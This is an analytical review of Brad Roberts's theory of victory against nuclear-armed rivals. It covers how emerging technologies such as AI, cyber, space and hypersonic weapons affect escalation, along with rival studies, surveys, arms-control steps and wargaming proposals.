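Roberts found that "essentially every hypothesis" about disruptive effects had produced a counter-hypothesis, and he doubted that anyone could easily settle the disputes with so little real data. Many authors assume that a technology is disruptive and therefore dangerous, when they should demonstrate it. They rarely say how long a technology will take to mature, and conflating the timelines creates "a misleading picture of nearly unmanageable complexity." Most also study one technology at a time, although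 a leader in a crisis would face several at once.

Roberts rejects two scenarios that a reader could draw from this literature. In the first, all the worst predictions come true and complexity overwhelms everybody. He objects that the problems would have to arrive almost together, but they are developing at different speeds. In the second, governments see the danger and stop competing. He replies that no major power can stay out of the competition if that would leave it badly exposed.

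Roberts expects war to favor the side best prepared to fight in all domains, and he thinks the risk of unwanted escalation will grow. In a crisis, he expects new technology to magnify old sources of instability and add some new ones. But he expects only a marginal effect on the nuclear threshold, because no technology yet available can be counted on to completely destroy an enemy's ability to retaliate.

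That is a good reason to doubt that a well-informed leader would attempt a disarming strike, but nuclear war could also start through entanglement, a false alarm or the coercive first use that Roberts fears most. None of these requires anyone to believe in a perfect first strike. His reassurance also applies only to crises. He lists unwanted escalation among the main dangers once a war has started, and he doesn't estimate how often it would become nuclear.

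Roberts proposed seven next steps, including filling gaps in the research, testing rival claims in debates or wargames, and building a risk-reduction strategy from the more hopeful claims. He also wanted the United States and NATO to study where they could gain an advantage, and he called for a survey of Russian and Chinese writing and an assessment of which major powers are running the most risk.

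### Several technologies at once

A year later, three of the colleagues who had worked on the bibliography studied the problem of combined technologies in *Nuclear decisionmaking, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky, 2022). They follow a regional war through five nuclear decisions, using technology they expected to matter between 2025 and 2030. A leader decides whether to send nuclear signals, whether to be the first to use a few nuclear weapons, how to respond to an enemy who has done so, whether to widen the attacks, and whether to start an all-out war.

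Roberts concludes that the same technologies can have opposite effects at different points in a conflict. AI-assisted surveillance, accurate hypersonic missiles with small nuclear warheads, and cyber and anti-satellite weapons might tempt a leader to strike early. After an enemy's limited nuclear attack, they might instead let him choose a smaller and more precise response. Strong missile defenses could also have opposite effects. They could convince an attacker that a very small nuclear strike would fail, which might lead him either to abandon the strike or to plan a larger one.

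The technologies also become less useful as a war goes on. A cyberattack may work only once, because the enemy then repairs the flaw. A leader considering a wider nuclear war may already have lost many of the sensors and communications meant to inform him. This is a useful correction to studies that assume a technology has a single effect. But Durkalec and colleagues reason about a generic leader and don't test their conclusions against cases or experiments. They also think political and military aims will often matter more than technology.

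### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ellison and colleagues asked 25 security experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how much each of five technologies affects strategic stability. The table gives the percentage who answered 4 or 5 for some of the tasks.

| Task | Hypersonic | Space | Cyber | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disarming first strike | 68 | 62 | 24 | 24 |
| Disrupting the enemy's targeting and analysis | 16 | 81 | 52 | 66 |
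| Disrupting the enemy's communications | 24 | 85 | 81 | 42 |

The sample is tiny, and apparently not everyone answered every question, since 62 percent of 25 people is 15.5. The experts also rated the size of an effect, not the probability of nuclear war. The pattern is still informative. Few of them thought AI would help much with a disarming strike, which fits Roberts's argument. Many more thought it could confuse an enemy about what was happening, and his argument does little to rule out that risk.

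Horowitz agrees that evidence is scarce and that there are good arguments on both sides. He predicts that the danger will be greatest in states such as Pakistan or North Korea, which might find automation more tempting than states that are confident in their second-strike forces and so have little reason to take risks with AI. If he is right, an effect that is marginal for the United States could be large for a country with a small, vulnerable arsenal. He also expects the risk to change over time, because people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and only later about the right amount.

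Roberts's caution about the pace of AI needs updating. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected algorithms to take about forty-five years to do mathematical research, but AI systems were doing it within ten. This weakens any reassurance based on AI maturing slowly, though it doesn't remove the other obstacles to finding submarines, such as the limits of batteries and underwater communications.

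The contributors to a 2026 journal roundtable are more pessimistic than Roberts, at least for the short to medium term. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, put much of the emphasis on psychology. People under time pressure rely on mental shortcuts and make large, systematic errors. Roberts's argument about the nuclear threshold depends on leaders recognizing that they can't escape retaliation, and a frightened leader with ten minutes to decide may not reason that way.

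Yet the best real-world evidence that Trinkunas and Lin offer supports Roberts's view. The war in Ukraine has involved hypersonic missiles, cyberattacks, satellite intelligence and long-range drones, and none of them has so far contributed to nuclear escalation. But this is only one war, and Russia did not have to fear a nuclear strike from Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons.

Researchers have also begun testing language models in simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that leading models reason in sophisticated ways in these simulations, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates models' tendencies in escalation, proliferation and arms control scenarios. This work can help show what advice a model might give, though sophisticated reasoning isn't necessarily cautious. It is much weaker evidence about whether a president would follow that advice.

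### Who has the technology

Matthew Kroenig, a professor at Georgetown University, argues in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (2021) that most of this debate has the wrong starting point, because the effect of a technology depends on which state holds it. The United States and its allies want to preserve the international order, so he expects them to use a military advantage to deter attacks. Russia and China want to change that order and might use the same advantage to seize territory. A drone that makes it easier to invade Taiwan could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if it doesn't threaten any nuclear weapons.

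He also rejects the idea that a leader who fears a disarming attack must "use it or lose it." Such a leader has other choices, all less damaging than starting a nuclear war.

Kroenig is right that studies of identical, nameless states leave out the reasons wars begin, and his argument fits Roberts's account of Red well. It is less convincing about American advantages. He finds it very hard to imagine Washington using them to attack Russia or China, but stability depends on whether Moscow and Beijing agree. If they don't, they could move toward launch on warning as the United States gets better at finding their mobile missiles. Ukraine's use of drones against a larger invader supports his view that it matters who holds a new technology, though it also shows that new technology can help a country that neither side had counted as a leading military power.

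### Whether restraint needs a near-disaster

Roberts thinks rivals might eventually accept new rules or even formal agreements, because none of them can escape vulnerability by competing. But he expects them to keep competing until they lose hope of a lasting advantage. In his view, limits meant to make crises safer will probably need diplomatic champions and "a near-brush" with disaster.

Governments have since made some modest commitments without an AI-related nuclear scare to prompt them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, and Horowitz counts sixty countries that support a political declaration on responsible military use of AI. These steps required little change. The Pentagon, for example, had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Trinkunas and Lin describe the Biden-Xi agreement as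 excluding AI from nuclear command and control, but the presidents agreed only on human control of the weapons, which leaves room for AI in warning and analysis. China also declined to join the more than 60 countries that endorsed a plan for military AI in Seoul in September 2024.

Stricter limits would be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but can't see from outside how much of a drone's behavior its software decides. Horowitz therefore suggests starting with an agreement to share information about autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Ellison and colleagues would build on shared concerns about space, since debris from a destroyed satellite endangers every country's satellites. Limits on attacking early-warning satellites would also do more to address entanglement than a promise about who gives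 the order to launch.

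## Roberts's proposed American answer and the objections to it

Roberts expects the major powers to keep competing, so he wants the United States and its allies to know how they would win if a crisis turned into a war. His answer, the Blue theory of victory, is meant to weaken Russian and Chinese leaders' confidence that escalation would benefit them. If Russian leaders think that hitting a Polish airfield would make NATO stop, the United States and its allies have to give them reasons to doubt it before the strike, and again before each later step.

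By Roberts's definition, Blue can win without conquering anyone, as long as it preserves the sovereignty and safety of the United States and its allies, the regional order under attack, and America's standing as a protector.

### The escalation calculus

In 2020 Roberts rejected two familiar organizing ideas, deterrence and escalation control. He thought deterrence was too strongly associated with nuclear strategy and the Cold War and offered little new thinking about how to win. He called escalation control impossible against a major nuclear power. Even if American forces had the technical means to control a fight in a narrow military sense, they probably couldn't stop the enemy from hurting the United States in some other way.

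Roberts's alternative, counter-escalation, is a strategy for influencing how an enemy decides whether to escalate. It draws on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, which describes an enemy as weighing the benefits, costs and risks of an action against those of the alternatives, including doing nothing. Roberts applies this to escalation and calls it the escalation calculus. Escalation dominance is more ambitious because it requires enough superiority at every level of violence to leave the enemy no useful move. Under counter-escalation the enemy still has such moves, but Blue tries to convince it that they aren't worth the risk.

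A formula that is not Roberts's own, with invented numbers, illustrates how this works. Suppose holding back is worth 0 to Red, and Red escalates if pB − C − rL is greater than 0. B is what Red gains if escalation makes Blue give way, and p is the chance that it does. C is the harm Red expects from escalating, whatever the outcome. L is the loss if the war gets out of hand, and r is the chance of that. Let B be 100, C be 20 and L be 500.

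| Red's beliefs | p | r | pB − C − rL | Red's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.6 | 0.05 | 60 − 20 − 25 = +15 | Escalate |
| After Blue improves resilience and missile defense | 0.4 | 0.05 | 40 − 20 − 25 = −5 | Hold back |
| After Blue makes a runaway war look likelier | 0.6 | 0.09 | 60 − 20 − 45 = −5 | Hold back |

The last two rows give the same result, but lowering p is more attractive to Blue than raising r. Lowering p makes an attack less useful. Raising r relies on fear of a catastrophe that Blue would share, and if the danger is real, Blue has nearly doubled it. Also, no leader could reliably tell a 5 percent risk from a 9 percent one.

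All these numbers are Red's beliefs, so a capability that Red doesn't know about cannot change them. This is why Roberts's plan for NATO includes so many demonstrations, such as ones showing that allied missile defenses work and that allied forces can get through Russian defenses.

Holding back may also be worth less than zero to Red. If a Russian army is collapsing and the Kremlin fears for its survival, holding back might be worth −30, which makes escalating, at −5, the better choice. Blue's success on the battlefield can therefore make escalation more tempting to Red. Roberts partly allows for this, since he wants Red to have an alternative that "safeguards some interests even if it falls short of victory."

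### The countermeasures

Roberts starts with conventional forces that Red cannot quickly overwhelm. NATO's multinational force on its northern flank includes troops from all three of the alliance's nuclear powers, the United States, Britain and France. Russia would have to kill soldiers from many countries to seize territory there, and could end up in a long war. But Roberts concedes that a strong forward force can also be a tempting target, as the American fleet at Pearl Harbor was in 1941.

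Roberts wants limited missile defenses to spoil small attacks, including some protection for Washington against cruise missiles. An attacker who hopes to frighten NATO with four missiles couldn't be sure that any would arrive, and firing forty would start a bigger war than he wants. Roberts still relies on the threat of massive retaliation to deter a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

Resilience means being able to keep working under attack or recover quickly. Russia gains little by disrupting a port's computers if the port can unload tanks without them, or by destroying a satellite if others can take over its work. Roberts would also disperse American operations and better protect the ports where troops embark and land. Resilience is probably the safest part of his plan, since it threatens nobody and helps even if Blue has misread Red's psychology.

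Non-nuclear strike is riskier. Blue would retaliate sharply for missile attacks in the region, and Roberts's NATO plan includes hitting supporting military assets inside Russia. According to Potter, Buchanan and Wesson (2026), in *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries*, Tyler Bowen of the US Naval War College holds that conventional coercion can work in a nuclear crisis only if the attacks succeed militarily without crossing certain escalation thresholds and a strong nuclear force backs them. Bowen advises respecting geographic boundaries and sparing some weapons that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. A strike on such launchers in Kaliningrad would go against both recommendations.

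If Red carries out a limited nuclear attack, Roberts would have Blue reply in proportion. He expects the reply to show Red's leaders that they have misjudged Blue's resolve. He argues that they would then stop, because another nuclear attack would give Blue even more reason to fight. This is the least secure part of the theory, because Red's leaders would have just taken an enormous risk, and Roberts warns that they might have expected a proportionate reply and be ready to absorb it.

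Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, whose 2019 article Potter and colleagues summarize, argue that China doubts anyone could control a nuclear war once it began. That belief makes a limited Chinese first strike less likely. But if a nuclear war did begin, Chinese leaders might not recognize a small American strike as an attempt to limit it.

Roberts also disputes the three asymmetries behind Red's confidence. He argues that American stakes would be high, because giving way would damage every US guarantee and teach other countries that nuclear threats work. He thinks a costly war would expose the weak legitimacy of the governments in Moscow and Beijing, whereas divided democracies usually unite when attacked. He also thinks geography matters little, since an attack on the American homeland would give the United States a new reason to fight. These arguments are fairly convincing about a war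 in which Red has already killed Americans, but less so about the first days of a Baltic crisis, when an American president could still treat it as a problem for other countries.

### Europe, Taiwan and the neglected theater

Roberts built his regional versions largely from ideas that experts were already discussing. The NATO plan has seven stages, from the peacetime contest to deterring a nuclear attack on the United States. Five of them include the task of eroding Russia's confidence in its next escalatory step. For example, while NATO is driving Russian troops out of a seized town, it should also show that it can handle the missile attacks Russia might try next.

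NATO also has nuclear sharing, under which the United States keeps bombs in Europe that allied aircraft could deliver. Roberts thinks this shows Moscow that several governments are prepared to stand together under nuclear attack, and that a war against NATO would automatically involve American nuclear forces.

Nothing similar exists in East Asia. The United States has separate alliances with Japan and South Korea, whose relationship with each other is uneasy, and it must prepare for North Korea as well as China. Two governments can agree more easily than NATO's thirty could in 2020, but an enemy could exploit the obvious division between them.

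One premise of the Taiwan version is that China would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons first, even to reverse a defeat. Taiwan would still be there, so China could accept the loss and wait for a better chance. Waiting might make sense for China but be intolerable for a leader who had staked his rule on the island. Another premise is that Chinese attacks on American forces or allies would bring out Americans' sense of shared history and values. Roberts uses almost the same words about Europe, where the claim is easier to believe.

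A war in Europe or Asia would draw American forces away from the other region. If American aircraft and ships left Europe to defend Taiwan, Russia might see an opportunity in the Baltic, and Putin and Xi might even coordinate their attacks. Roberts sees two remedies and says the United States needs both.

One remedy is to rely more on nuclear weapons in the neglected theater. This could mean moving some back to Europe or stationing them permanently in or near East Asia. Allies would want a say in how the United States might use them, and the change would reverse decades of bipartisan efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons. The other remedy is to depend more on allies and help them acquire better strike weapons. American officials have been wary of this because an ally with its own long-range missiles could escalate without asking Washington.

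Nuclear threats seem a poor substitute for missing troops because they are hardest to believe against the small, quick seizures that an opportunistic attacker would prefer. Stronger allied forces would deal with that problem more directly. The two wars might also be in the same region. Markus Garlauskas of the Atlantic Council, another writer in Potter and colleagues' survey, warns that a war with either China or North Korea could draw in the other, and that the United States is not ready for a limited nuclear war against both.

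Roberts also applies the theory to the gray zone. His model is NSC 68, a 1950 government paper on containing the Soviet Union. Blue would deny Red small gains, compete harder in science and technology, offer lasting cooperation, and outlast the governments in Moscow and Beijing. Blue would succeed if their leaders accepted the international order or tried to change it only by peaceful political means. The offer of cooperation conflicts with the plan to outlast these governments, since insecure rulers are unlikely to trust Blue's promises while it waits for them to lose power.

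### No weapon is a cure

Roberts is scathing about technological shortcuts. He writes that people have at various times presented missile defense, long-range conventional strike, nuclear modernization and hypersonic missiles as the solution to instability. He wants several of these himself, but each solves only part of the problem. None of the nine hypotheses in his generic Blue theory mentions AI.

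Roberts considers dominance over Russia or China unattainable because both have the will and the means to prevent it. He reports that senior officials often dismiss the danger of escalation by saying that the enemy wouldn't dare, since the United States could turn the enemy's country into a "glass parking lot." When asked whether the American president and public would regard such ruin as victory, they usually say nothing.

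Integrated deterrence is the attempt to plan all these tools together. Roberts matches each tool to the decisions it might influence. Conventional forces, for example, can deny Red a quick win, and nuclear sharing is meant to shake Red's belief that a single nuclear strike would sober NATO without enraging it. He complains that in practice each administration splits the work among separate policy reviews that never produce a coherent answer. Costlow (2025), a former Pentagon official, makes a similar complaint in *Deterrence is Integrated in Theory, but not in Practice*. He points out that deterring a strategic attack has always been the whole defense establishment's job, because a crisis can turn into a conventional war and then a nuclear one.

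### Can Blue sober Red without enraging it?

Roberts doubts that Russia could sober NATO with limited violence, yet his own theory calls for Blue to "shock" leaders in Moscow and Beijing into seeing that they have miscalculated. He cautions that American attacks might instead enrage Red's leaders. If they came to fear for their country's integrity or their own control of it, they might escalate further and reject any way out that Blue offered.

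Roberts doubts Russia's method most when the two sides' stakes are roughly equal, and he insists that Blue's stake is no smaller than Red's. If he is right on both points, Blue should expect its own measured violence to fail too.

A partial defense of the Blue theory is that Blue would be asking for less than Red. Red wants the United States to abandon an ally, while Blue wants Red to give up something it has only just seized. Much of the Blue theory also works by making Red's attacks fail, which doesn't require inflicting a precise amount of pain. These points help the case for missile defense and resilience, but not for strikes on Russian territory or a nuclear reply.

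Allies might also waver. Roberts proposes to reassure them by moving in more forces and integrating these more closely with allied forces. He adds that if Red attacked the allies harder, they might press Washington for a decisive outcome, which would raise the risk to Red. But they might equally press for a ceasefire, and he admits that reassurance could fail as the war widened.

Roberts leaves open whether victory requires punishing Red. If Russia destroyed a Polish air base with a nuclear weapon and then withdrew from Lithuania, the old border would be restored, but many Poles would not consider that a just ending. Punishing Russia may provoke another nuclear attack, while leaving it unpunished may lead other governments to conclude that a state can use a nuclear weapon and survive. Roberts says that nobody should wish this dilemma away, but adds that, in theory, Blue won't face it, because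 strong American nuclear forces make any nuclear escalation too risky for Red. This comes close to wishing the dilemma away, since it arises only if that deterrent has already failed.

### RAND's case for denial

A 2024 RAND study by Jacob Heim, Zachary Burdette and Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga compared five American theories of victory for a limited war with China over Taiwan. Each can be expressed in the terms of the illustration above, although RAND doesn't use those terms.

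- Denial destroys the ships and aircraft carrying the invasion, which lowers p.
- Military cost imposition uses measures such as a blockade or strategic air attacks to raise C.
- Devaluing makes Taiwan less worth seizing, which lowers B.
- Brinkmanship threatens escalation, which raises r.
- Dominance soundly defeats China's armed forces, so that it matters much less what Chinese leaders want.

Potter and colleagues describe *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others* (Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) as recommending both denial and cost imposition. Heim and colleagues do consider both viable, but they argue that denial best balances the chance of success against the need to manage escalation. They advise against relying on military cost imposition, partly because it is hard to find a "sweet spot" of targets that matter enough to make Beijing stop but not so much that losing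 them makes it escalate. The dosage problem therefore applies to the United States too.

Roberts combines denial, cost and risk without saying which should come first, and RAND's ranking is a useful corrective. He complains that American experts think too much about imposing costs and too little about imposing risk, whereas RAND regards brinkmanship as unsound for Taiwan. RAND has the better argument for starting with denial, because sinking an invasion fleet reduces China's chance of taking the island whatever its leaders feel.

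But denial does not guarantee an end to the war. China could lose its fleet and keep firing missiles, or use a nuclear weapon to avoid defeat, and Blue would then need an answer to Roberts's question about limited nuclear attack. *Deterrence Adaptation and the Strategy of Denial* (Albertson, 2026) is the reading for a dialogue on this connection that CGSR scheduled for June 30 and July 1, 2026.

### What Roberts has changed since 2020

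Roberts has put the word "deterrence" back at the center of his thinking. In *Between Tragedy and Catastrophe* (2025), as Potter and colleagues summarize it, he argues that "intra-war deterrence" should guide American and allied preparations. Ifri, a French research institute, defines this as the ability to limit escalation after a conflict has begun, and particularly to keep it from becoming nuclear. The method is much the same as before, since Blue still tries to influence the enemy's view of costs, benefits and risks. But the emphasis has moved from winning toward restraining Red, which could mean that Red declines to escalate, de-escalates or ends the war.

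Roberts still rejects "escalation control", and he now rejects "escalation management" as well. By contrast, the Trump administration's 2026 National Defense Strategy makes escalation management a guiding consideration for nuclear modernization, according to CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*.

Roberts has changed his position more on nuclear forces. In 2020 he described a larger nuclear role as a difficult choice for the second theater. His 2023 study group said the United States should consider a larger arsenal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In *The Next Chapter in US Nuclear Policy*, Roberts (2024) asked whether the much-reduced arsenal was still large enough and of the right kind, in both long-range weapons and those meant for regional war. He also described nuclear weapons as central to both Chinese and Russian strategy, which undercuts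 the premise that China would probably not use them first over Taiwan.

In the same essay he wrote that arms control was "no longer available" for managing the competition. Russia had suspended its participation in New START, China refused to take part in arms control, and rivals sometimes read American restraint as decline. This is a large change for someone who helped lead a review aimed at reducing the role of nuclear weapons, though he attributes it to what Russia, China and North Korea have done since.

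He suggests that expanding the arsenal could be a "costly signal", a move that reveals resolve because it is expensive or unpopular. This is a doubtful answer to Red's theory of victory. Russian leaders already know that the United States could destroy their country, so extra warheads barely change L. They doubt that an American president would risk nuclear war for Lithuania, and willingness to pay for more missiles is weak evidence that a president would. The need to deter two large nuclear powers at once is a better argument for expansion.

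The number of weapons needed depends partly on what Washington wants them to do. The Pentagon is conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, who leads it, reportedly wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, the requirement to be able to weaken an enemy's nuclear attack by striking first at its forces. Each new Chinese missile silo adds a target under that requirement, so relaxing it would weaken the case for a larger arsenal.

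### Testing the theory

Roberts wanted wargames to test theories of victory, but he found most existing games unsuitable. They usually focus on how battles are fought, whereas his theory is about how national leaders decide what losses and risks to accept. Most also aim to educate the players rather than test a hypothesis, which would require many teams to play the same crisis with one thing changed, such as whether Blue has missile defenses, so that researchers could compare their decisions.

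Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum have done something like this with an online wargame and survey experiments. Potter and colleagues report that the two found limited support for the idea that tailored nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely, and that players chose lower-yield weapons over higher-yield ones when they had both. The weapons that make Roberts's small, proportionate reply possible may therefore also make nuclear use easier to choose.

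His other proposal was a new form of net assessment, which compares two sides' strengths, vulnerabilities and strategies as well as their weapons. Without one, he wrote, NATO could not tell whether its improvements since 2014 would shake Putin's confidence. In December 2025, CGSR held a net assessment workshop on the balance among the United States, Russia and China, and Roberts helped prepare the summary, *The Dynamic Tripolar Strategic Balance* (Arroyo, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026).

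The center planned a wargaming workshop on theories of victory for February 2026, using a platform built for repeated games. Potter and colleagues' reading list includes questions about what would bring each side to its culminating point and how the threat of a second war would affect decisions in the first. Roberts reported in 2025 that wargames so far had shown little agreement among experts about how to make intra-war deterrence succeed against China, Russia or North Korea.
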